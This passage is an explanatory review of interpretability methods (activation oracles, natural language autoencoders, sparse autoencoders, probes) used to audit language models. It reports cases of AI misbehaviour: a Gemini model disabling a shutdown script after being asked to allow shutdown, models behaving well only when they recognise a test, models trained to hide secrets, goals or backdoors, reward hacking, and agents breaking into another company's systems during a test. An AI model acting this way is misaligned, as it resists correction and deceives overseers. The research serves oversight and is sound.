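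In one example, the second prompt listed a few names with short descriptions and ended with the placeholder. The saved activation came from the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B. With activations from the first two layers, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. At layer 4 it described a royal title for women, and at layer 6 it described Diana herself. The model thus seems to combine the name's tokens over the first six layers, where the logit lens usually shows little.

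Ghandeharioun and colleagues also tested whether Patchscopes could extract 12 kinds of facts from GPT-J, such as a country's currency. It did significantly better than trained linear classifiers on six and worse on one. It identified companies' chief executives correctly 48% of the time, compared with 5% for the classifiers. But the scoring was more lenient for Patchscopes, which passed if the answer appeared anywhere in 20 tokens of output for any choice of insertion layer, while the classifier was scored on a single prediction. In practice, someone who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which layer's output to believe.

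The model can also add information of its own. If the saved activation represents only "France", the prompt "The capital of X is" will still produce "Paris", because the later layers can look up the capital. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the model can produce the answer from the activation, not that the activation contains it. Inserting the activation at a late layer causes another problem for longer outputs, because the placeholder's original activations remain in the earlier layers and the words that follow can attend to them.

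Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how much describing a model's activations in words adds to reading the input. They gave Llama 3.1 8B only the original text and the question, and it correctly answered 64% of questions on six kinds of facts. Patchscopes got 38%, and a version of the model trained to answer questions about activations also got 64%. These benchmarks therefore can't show that a method reveals anything beyond the prompt. In a further experiment, the interpreting model often answered from its own knowledge, which the model under study lacked.

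### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a copy of a model that researchers have fine-tuned to answer questions about the original's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, write a question with one or more placeholder tokens and add the saved activations to the placeholders after an early layer:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

Here h is the placeholder's own activation and v is the saved activation. If h has length 10 and v has length 300, the formula adds a vector of length 10 in the direction of v. This rescaling lets the oracle take activations of very different sizes as input, including differences between two models' activations.

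The training set has about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about a hidden system prompt, and others are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive. In the largest group, the oracle has to give the words just before or after the point where the activations came from. Training took 10 H100-hours for Qwen3 8B, or about $40 at the price used earlier for SAEs. That is no more than it costs to train a typical SAE for one layer of a model this size, though the oracle can read activations from three depths.

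Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models trained to hide information. On the Gemma models that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to hide a word, an oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The prompts asked for the secret directly, which puts the logit lens at a disadvantage. In another test, the secret was an encoded instruction, and the oracle's lead was smaller, 59% to 52%. The oracles' training data included no activations from these fine-tuned models.

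*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an independent test on Qwen3 models, found much worse performance. About half of the answers in one experiment were too vague to be useful. Another experiment used two versions of each problem, one with all the necessary information and one with some of it missing. The oracle received activations from phrases that were identical in both versions, such as "No, because it's a". Its verdict was the same in 53 of 54 cases, and it never identified what was missing. When asked to predict the results of arithmetic problems, it kept answering "10" and "12", even when the correct result was −8,369.

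This may be partly because the oracle was trained to predict nearby words, which rewards it for recovering the text. It can then answer questions about the text well without having picked up anything about the model's reasoning. The questions can also suggest their own answers. On topics that Qwen3 censors, the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them, because it is a copy of Qwen3 and fine-tuning had weakened the censorship. Asking the same question without the activations is therefore an essential control.

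In one case, an oracle did detect something that readers of the text could not: when the researchers steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the steering before the output changed. *Building better activation oracles* reports that a revised training recipe makes oracles easier to use but only marginally more capable.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question. Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026. It resembles an SAE in that it compresses an activation and then reconstructs it, but the compressed form is a passage of English instead of a list of latents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two fine-tuned copies of the model under study:

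- **The verbaliser** receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
- **The reconstructor** reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. It consists of the model's layers up to the one under study, followed by a learned linear map and offset.

Both copies first learn from summaries that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, writes of ordinary texts. Without this start, some descriptions degenerated into garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode. After it, the pair explains about 30–40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning then trains the verbaliser to maximise

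reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the reconstruction. For each activation, the verbaliser writes several descriptions, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The reconstructor trains at the same time to turn these descriptions back into activations.

Suppose the activation is (0.6, 0.8), and the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6) from one description and (1, 0) from another. The squared errors are 0.08 and 0.80, so the verbaliser becomes more likely to write descriptions like the first. No step in training checks whether the descriptions are true. A separate penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its starting style, which helps keep the text readable. The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance.

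### Results from audits

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to study an early version that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned the language long before the model used it, as though the user were a non-native English speaker. This led the team to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

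NLA descriptions also suggest that models recognise tests more often than they say so in their output. In a test of destructive actions during coding, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that the descriptions mentioned an evaluation in 16% of cases, although the model's own output never did. On real conversations the figure was below 1%. The share rose when the researchers steered the model towards believing it was being tested and fell when they steered it the other way. This supports using the share to compare situations, but not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

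In a controlled audit, an AI agent had to discover why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. This version exploited known biases in the systems that score its answers, as did the model with a hidden aim in the J-lens tests. Without access to the training data, the agent found the cause in only 12–15% of attempts with an NLA, but in under 3% with other tools, including an SAE. The results also depended heavily on the layer used. An NLA for a layer two thirds of the way through the model showed individual biases but not the motive behind them.

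Editing a description can test whether it reflects something the model uses. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This is good evidence that the model planned the rhyme, but it doesn't validate the description's other claims.

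### Invented detail

Most of the specific claims in a description may be wrong. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked descriptions from Anthropic's four public NLAs against the source texts and found that between 76% and 93% of the claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. For a text about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, the description called him "Kristopher Ellis" and later "Tracy Ellzell". Even so, a second model given only the descriptions could pick the correct continuation of a text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

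These results are compatible because a false description can still identify the right activation. For example, a passage that names the wrong king of the right dynasty brings the reconstructor close to the target. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, mainly object that good reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to find the activation, not that the text describes it faithfully. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, cites an NLA that started from implausible descriptions and reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, though it made only about a tenth as many plausible claims.

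Denamganaï also tested how well another language model could use the descriptions to tell a true account of a conversation from false ones that differed in one or two details. On a scale from 0% for chance to 100% for perfect, it scored 12% with the descriptions for Qwen2.5 7B and about 25% with those for Gemma 3 12B. With the transcript, it scored 92–100%. In a harder case, where a hint in the prompt had changed the model's answer, a linear probe (a classifier trained on labelled activations) could detect this in the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

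In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3 8B to judge writers' ages and native languages and the periods of old books. The model was usually more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of a few activations than when it read the texts themselves. The descriptions therefore contain some information that the model doesn't report when asked directly. A short final stage of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones also made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but applying the same rewards and penalties throughout training made them vague.

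Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 training steps, but some then fell while reconstruction kept improving. Lek and colleagues found that false claims and poor writing increased as reconstruction improved, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims. Neither result supports choosing an NLA by its explained variance.

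Anthropic advises reading descriptions for themes instead of details and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. Such claims were more often true in its tests. An important finding still needs support from another method, such as steering or changing the prompt.

### A new decoder for each model

Oracles and NLAs don't need a dictionary, but they still have to be trained. Both normally start as copies of the model under study, and reading an unrelated model's activations works badly so far. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral 8B to read activations from Llama 3.1 8B, it answered at most 20% of questions correctly on any of the six kinds of facts, while Llama reading its own activations scored 41–84%. Transfer to fine-tuned versions of the model under study works better. Karvonen and colleagues used their oracles on such versions without retraining, and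 Anthropic reports that NLAs also transfer well, though it hasn't studied this carefully.

An NLA can take far more compute to train than an SAE. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, or about $2,300 at $4 per GPU-hour. That is as much as the earlier estimate for SAEs at all 64 layers of a model of the same size, but the NLA covers only one layer. An NLA also generates hundreds of tokens for every activation, so Anthropic considers it impractical to use one on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Public NLAs exist for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B, so it makes sense to check for one before training.

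| Method | What must be trained | What comes out | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | A ranked list of tokens | Misses or distorts concepts in early layers |
| Jacobian lens | Nothing, but each layer needs a fitted matrix | A ranked list of tokens | Leaves out what single tokens can't express |
| Neurons | Nothing, but each neuron needs a description | Active neurons with their descriptions | Descriptions may not hold for weak activations or unusual text |
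| Patchscopes | Nothing, if the model reads its own activations | A short continuation of a chosen prompt | The model adds knowledge that the activation may not contain |
| Activation oracle | One fine-tuned copy of the model | An answer to a chosen question | Guesses from the question or from nearby text |
| Natural language autoencoder | Two fine-tuned copies of the model | A description in several short paragraphs | Invents details that fit the general theme |

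## What is lost when a model has no dictionary

Researchers can still study a model that has no dictionary by reading it with a lens, examining its neurons or training a decoder to describe its activations. How much they miss depends on whether these methods can do what a dictionary would have done, and several studies allow direct comparisons. Missing dictionaries also affect the whole field, because researchers tend to choose models that have them.

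### Research on the same few models

Cywiński and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B to keep secrets, and noted that public SAEs existed for both. Training a model to keep a secret word took only 300 conversations plus some unrelated chat data, so the same method would probably have worked on many other open models.

Other researchers then used secret-word models built on Gemma to test methods that need no SAE. Karvonen and colleagues tried their activation oracles on them. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for tokens that a fine-tuned model scores higher than the original model does. For the model whose secret word was "smile", these tokens included "selfies", "emojis" and "photographs", but not "smile" itself. Google published SAEs for Gemma 2 in 2024, and this probably still influences which models researchers choose for testing methods that don't use SAEs.

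No one seems to have published a count of which models SAE papers use, but it is easy to find papers that use the same few. Borobia and colleagues, Gupte and colleagues, and Duan all used Gemma 2 2B to study how compression affects a dictionary, so the evidence on compression comes mostly from small Google models. On Neuronpedia, 30 of the 40 listed models are versions of Gemma or Qwen.

Clustering makes it hard to tell which findings are general. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, used existing SAEs for GPT-2 small, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B to calculate an upper limit on each model's average loss. Leaving out the margin for sampling error, the limit is

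model's loss ≤ loss with SAE reconstructions + average change in loss + allowance for missing latents

The allowance covers inputs that activate latents that were not active in an earlier sample of text. If the limit is close to the model's real loss, the SAE has preserved most of what the model uses to make predictions. Later layers of Llama 3 8B gave much tighter limits than early and middle ones, while depth mattered far less in GPT-2 small.

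Someone who tested only Llama could easily have recommended later layers for every model. To check the pattern on a model without SAEs, a researcher would first have to train SAEs at several depths.

GPT-2 is one of the easiest models to find SAEs for, but very small models carry a further risk. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) warn that GPT-2 small is so far from current frontier models that a study of it may uncover quirks that don't generalise.

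### Audits without feature tools

Outside auditors of the most capable closed models usually lack the access they would need to use a dictionary. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the evaluation group METR never mentions activations or interpretability in its 91-page report on the incident. But METR couldn't run the main model involved, so a dictionary would have been no use to it.

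A developer can read its own model's activations, but may find it easier not to. In an example from Nanda and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a terminal when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

Methods that use a model's internals took a lot of resources to apply to a model like Gemini, so the team started by reading its written reasoning, which suggested that Gemini was confused about which of two conflicting instructions to follow. When the team added that shutdown took priority over the maths, Gemini always complied. The team ended the investigation there, without needing a dictionary or any other tool for reading activations.

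This approach works only while models write down the reasoning that matters. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this trend continues, auditors will have a greater need for methods that read activations, though not necessarily for dictionaries.

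### Dependence on a few developers

Outsiders who want a dictionary for every layer mostly depend on Google, Alibaba and a few research groups for computing power and sometimes for training data. The Qwen team trained the SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* on text from its in-house pretraining data, so an outside researcher can't train a second SAE on the same text to see which latents recur. If a new run on other text gives different latents, either the seed or the text could be the cause.

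The groups that release dictionaries also decide which questions are easy to study. *Qwen-Scope* covers only the residual stream, so someone who wants to know what a particular MLP contributes has to train a dictionary for that MLP.

This dependence is much weaker for a single layer. Training an SAE on one layer of Qwen3.5-27B costs an estimated $110, so a small research group can train its own and choose the text, site and seed. But it can't easily replace a full suite of SAEs with labels, which tracing requires.

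### Finding a secret

The simplest way to test a dictionary's value is to give researchers the same problem with and without one. Cywiński and colleagues did this in their first study of secret words, using 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each with a different secret word, and ten prompts per copy. The SAE came from Gemma Scope and had about 16,000 latents. Both the SAE and the logit lens read layer 32. For the SAE, a program averaged each latent's activation over a response, picked the most active latents and used a prepared table to convert them to words.

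The team also tried methods that use only text. In prefilling, they wrote the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret word is", and let the model continue. In another method, a separate model, Gemma 3 12B, read the hints and guessed the word.

| Method | Copies whose word it found at least once | Correct attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% | 2.4% |
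| Prefilling before the game | 15% | 2% |
| Prefilling after three turns of the game | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| SAE, one guess | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| SAE, five guesses | 55% | 35% |

With five guesses, the logit lens succeeded on 15 copies and the SAE on 11. The four-copy gap could be due to chance, and the two methods were equally accurate over all 200 attempts. On this task, the dictionary therefore had no measurable advantage over the logit lens, which needs no training.

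The task suited the logit lens because each secret was a single token. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that an SAE may work better with more complex secrets. However, the prepared table probably helped the SAE, since an auditor without that table would have to rely on the latents' labels.

The models had learned to give hints that identify the word, which makes the 95% success rate for guessing from those hints less impressive. The team doesn't expect guessing from hints to work on a model that hides a goal.

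The second study added some models that hid what they had learned about the user's gender and others that hid an instruction written in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret from each method's output.

The most active latents are often those that fire on almost any text, so the team ranked them by

score = average value × log(1 / share of tokens on which the latent fires)

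With natural logarithms, a latent that has an average value of 10 and fires on half of all tokens scores 10 × 0.69 = 6.9. A latent that has an average value of 3 and fires on one token in 1,000 scores 3 × 6.9 = 20.7, so it ranks first.

The SAE and the logit lens both helped the auditor in every setting, but the best methods again used only text. One was prefilling, and the other had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, which seems to avoid some of its training to keep the secret. These two methods don't need access to the weights, but the provider has to let users write part of the model's answer or have the model continue the user's message.

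In all of these tests, the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, so the tests don't show whether a dictionary can reveal that a model has a secret.

### Detecting a chosen concept

When researchers already know which concept they want to detect, the usual alternative to a dictionary is a linear probe. They collect activations from texts with and without the concept and train a classifier of the form

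p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the activation, w is a learned list of weights, b is a learned offset, and p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. A probe for activations of 5,120 numbers has 5,121 parameters, compared with 839 million weights in an SAE of typical width.

Labels help a probe avoid false positives from other features that point in a similar direction. Suppose concept A has the direction (1, 0) and concept B has the direction (0.6, 0.8). If only B is present, with a strength of 5, the activation is (3, 4). A detector that uses A's own direction gives a score of 3, even though A is absent. A probe can learn the weights (1, −0.75), which give 3 − 3 = 0. If A is also present with a strength of 2, the activation is (5, 4) and the probe's score is 5 − 3 = 2, which matches A's strength.

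An SAE's encoder could learn the same weights, but its training loss rewards good reconstruction with few latents and has no term for how accurately the encoder detects A.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, measured the difference on artificial activations, so they knew which features each one contained. They drew these from a set of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The most common features appeared in up to 40% of activations and the rarest in about 0.05%. Some tended to appear together, and many formed trees, in which a narrow feature such as "golden retriever" could appear only when a broader one such as "dog" did.

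They trained SAEs of five designs on this data, giving each 4,096 latents and 200 million training activations. They tried several values of L0, with five seeds for each. For every latent, they found the true feature with the closest direction and measured how well the latent's firing predicted that feature. They then trained probes for the 4,096 most common features.

The measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of occurrences detected):

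F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The probes had an average precision of 0.980 and an average recall of 0.968, for an F1 of 0.974. The best SAEs, which used the Matryoshka design, reached about 0.88. For a feature that occurs 1,000 times, an F1 of 0.88 could mean 120 missed occurrences and 120 false alarms. At 0.974 there would be about 26 of each.

The experiment probably understates the gap for any particular concept. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, at least three quarters of the features have no latent of their own, and the SAE's score excludes them. But the conditions were ideal for probes, which had perfect labels and features that were linear by design. The experiment also counted latents as active at any value above zero, and a better threshold might have improved their scores.

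The SAEs made several times as many errors as the probes even though every feature in this data was a simple direction. At least part of the problem therefore lies in how SAEs learn, which weakens the common defence that they do badly on real models because real features aren't simple directions. Changing L0 didn't solve the problem, because allowing more active latents raised recall but lowered precision.

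SAEs also did worse than logistic-regression probes on real language models, in 2025 work by Kantamneni and colleagues that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite. Nanda and colleagues had hoped that a classifier built from a few interpretable latents would have an advantage on unfamiliar text, because they expected it to rely less on accidental patterns in its training data, but it mostly did not.

Companies that know what they want to detect now use probes, even if they also work on dictionaries. Goodfire, which published the SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, used probes to build its monitors for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies this behaviour and that probes can detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has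 an interest in such results.

Probes need labelled examples, and a dictionary can save that work if it already has a latent with the right label. A model's own neurons can save it too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons' descriptions, the passages that activated them most and their J-lens readings to choose neurons for detecting harmful text. These neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

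Researchers lose little by not having a dictionary if they already know which concept they want to detect. If they can collect a few hundred labelled examples, a probe trained on them will probably be a better detector than a latent. If they can't, they may still find a single neuron that detects the concept well enough to use.

### Steering towards a chosen concept

Steering with a latent adds a multiple of its decoder direction to the activation:

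h′ = h + αd

Here d is the direction and α sets the strength; a negative α suppresses the concept. The formula works with any direction, including one computed from a small set of examples. If the average activation is (3, 4) on texts with the concept and (1, 4) on texts without it, the difference is (2, 0). Subtracting that from the activation (5, 4) gives (3, 4).

In a safety audit before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

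According to Nanda and colleagues, SAEs did not beat this kind of steering, despite years of work on using them to find cleaner directions. The comparison covers one behaviour in one model, and their post gives no scores for it. But the case matters, and it comes from a well-resourced team that was working on a frontier model and had SAEs available.

Neurons also seem good enough for many steering tasks. An MLP neuron always adds the same direction to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's value, so this direction can serve as d. Shone and Dunlap found that neuron directions steered open models about as well as trained methods did.

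*Qwen-Scope* reports a successful example of steering with a latent. When a Qwen3 model was continuing a passage in modern Chinese, amplifying a latent for classical Chinese made it write in a classical style while keeping to the story. This shows that the latent can change the model's style, but not that it does so better than a direction computed from a few dozen classical and modern texts.

### Concepts nobody thought to look for

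These comparisons all start with a known target. Defenders of dictionaries can reply that a probe finds only what someone has decided to look for, while a dictionary offers tens of thousands of candidate features without any labelled examples. An auditor who doesn't suspect that a model recognises when it is being tested won't train a probe for this, but might notice a latent that represents it.

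Nanda and colleagues largely accept this argument. They call SAEs a powerful tool for discovery when the researcher has no particular target, and recommend building a dataset when there is one. They give three examples of discoveries made with SAEs:

- Models have internal signals for whether they know facts about a particular person or thing.
- Some models plan ahead without saying so.
- Researchers extracted a hidden goal that others had trained into a model.

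Of these examples, finding the hidden goal is the strongest evidence that SAEs help with audits, because the researchers didn't know beforehand what the goal was. But SAEs did poorly in the later audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, where a natural language autoencoder (NLA) helped far more.

The applications in *Qwen-Scope* also test the argument, because its developers wanted to show what SAEs can do in everyday model development. The last column of this table shows whether a researcher had to choose a concept first.

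| Application | What the SAE does | Concept chosen first? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing Chinese from English answers | Ranks the latents active on a faulty answer, then suppresses one | No, but the fault was visible in the text |
| Changing writing style | Amplifies a latent for classical Chinese | Yes |
| Classifying toxic text | Provides latents that respond to toxic text, which a simple rule combines | Yes |
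| Writing safety training data | Finds relevant latents and turns their descriptions into new examples | Only the general topic |
| Fine-tuning against mixed languages | Adds a penalty on language-specific latents | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning against repetition | Amplifies latents linked to repetition to produce bad examples | Yes |
| Comparing benchmarks | Compares the sets of latents that the questions activate | No |

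In most of these cases, the team knew what it was looking for, and a probe or steering direction might have been enough. In the work on repetition, for example, the problem was that a model seldom repeats itself endlessly during training, so it is seldom penalised for doing so. Steering the model to repeat itself supplies the missing bad examples, but the direction for repetition wouldn't have to come from an SAE.

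Comparing benchmarks relies on the whole dictionary. The Qwen team runs each question through a model, records which latents are active at the last token, and combines them into one set for the benchmark. If three questions activate the latents {1, 2}, {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the benchmark's set is {1, 2, 3}. Removing the first question leaves the set unchanged, which suggests the question is redundant.

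For example, one benchmark includes a problem about what percentage of a set of spools is blue, and another includes a problem about what percentage of a set of socks is red. Both require the same calculation. Researchers usually discover that two benchmarks overlap by testing many models on every question. Comparing latents requires running only one model, and nobody has to list the relevant skills in advance.

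This assumes that each latent represents a small skill. Some latents active at the last token will reflect a question's topic, wording or format, so two questions that need the same skills could look different just because one is about socks. One could also compare the questions' activations directly, without an SAE, but that wouldn't show which skills the questions share.

A list of concepts also helps people write safety data, because latents that no training example activates may point to gaps in the data. Li and colleagues used this idea to improve a toxicity detector. Probes can't find these gaps unless someone has already thought of every kind of harmful text.

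*Qwen-Scope* therefore supports the argument for discovery, but mainly for surveying large amounts of text. Its example of diagnosing a fault is less convincing, because anyone reading the output could see that the model had answered partly in Chinese, and the latent only confirmed this.

### Other ways to discover the unexpected

Open-ended discovery no longer requires a dictionary. Both lenses list tokens that nobody chose in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to find signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so.

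Shone and Dunlap looked for hidden behaviour in a fine-tuned model by comparing each of its neurons with the same neuron in the original. Neuron 500 in one model corresponds to neuron 500 in the other because fine-tuning starts from the original weights, so the comparison needs no matching step and no dictionary. They tested this on models deliberately trained to have faults, including backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

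A dictionary is still clearly faster than a text decoder. For Qwen3.5-27B, encoding one activation with an SAE of 81,920 latents takes about 0.8 billion operations. An NLA built from the same model would need about 54 billion operations for every token it writes, so a 300-token description would take about 16 trillion, roughly 19,000 times as many as the SAE. An auditor can run an SAE on millions of tokens and count which latents are unusually common, then use an NLA on a few places that look interesting.

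Reading neurons takes even less compute, since the model calculates their values anyway. If neurons are as easy to interpret as Shone and Dunlap, among others, have recently argued, the lack of a dictionary may matter little, even for large surveys. The evidence for that is only weeks old and covers few models. Nobody seems to have compared SAEs, neurons, lenses and NLAs on the same set of audits with unknown targets, which would be the best way to settle the question.

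### What the main developers are doing now

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and then gave them a lower priority. Nanda and colleagues explain that they had been measuring progress by reconstruction error and sparsity, without knowing how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. They learned more from concrete tasks, such as detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar text. They concluded that SAEs were useful, but not enough to justify the amount of work the field was putting into them.

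Nanda and colleagues published this in December 2025, less than three weeks before Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, its largest suite so far. The two decisions are compatible. Nanda and colleagues recommend trying methods that take little effort first, and the effort depends on what already exists. A method that isn't worth building can still be worth using if someone else has released it. They also say that researchers who have trained cross-layer transcoders and can easily trace computations with them should treat this as a standard tool.

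Anthropic's interpretability team also long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Lindsey writes that the team now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring models' activations and investigating why a model misbehaved. The team is also studying models at other levels of abstraction.

Work on SAEs continues at Anthropic. *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) presented a new variant in June through the company's fellowship programme. But Anthropic has never published dictionaries for its own models, and its recent releases for open models include NLAs. Alibaba, by contrast, presented *Qwen-Scope* in 2026 as a practical tool for developing models as well as studying them.

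None of these developers has said how many dictionaries it will publish, so what follows is inference. Full suites will probably remain rare, because few organisations can afford them and two of the leading interpretability teams now have other priorities. Google DeepMind may still release another suite, as it did after announcing its change of direction, but it would be unwise to plan a project around one. Alibaba has the clearest commercial reason to continue, since its suite makes Qwen models more attractive to developers.

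Dictionaries for single layers should be easier to find. Training one takes little compute, and outside researchers have already filled some of the gaps for Gemma 4. Many new models may therefore get one or two SAEs near the middle layer, with few labels and little testing. That would be enough for a first look at the model's features, but not for tracing a computation from one layer to the next.
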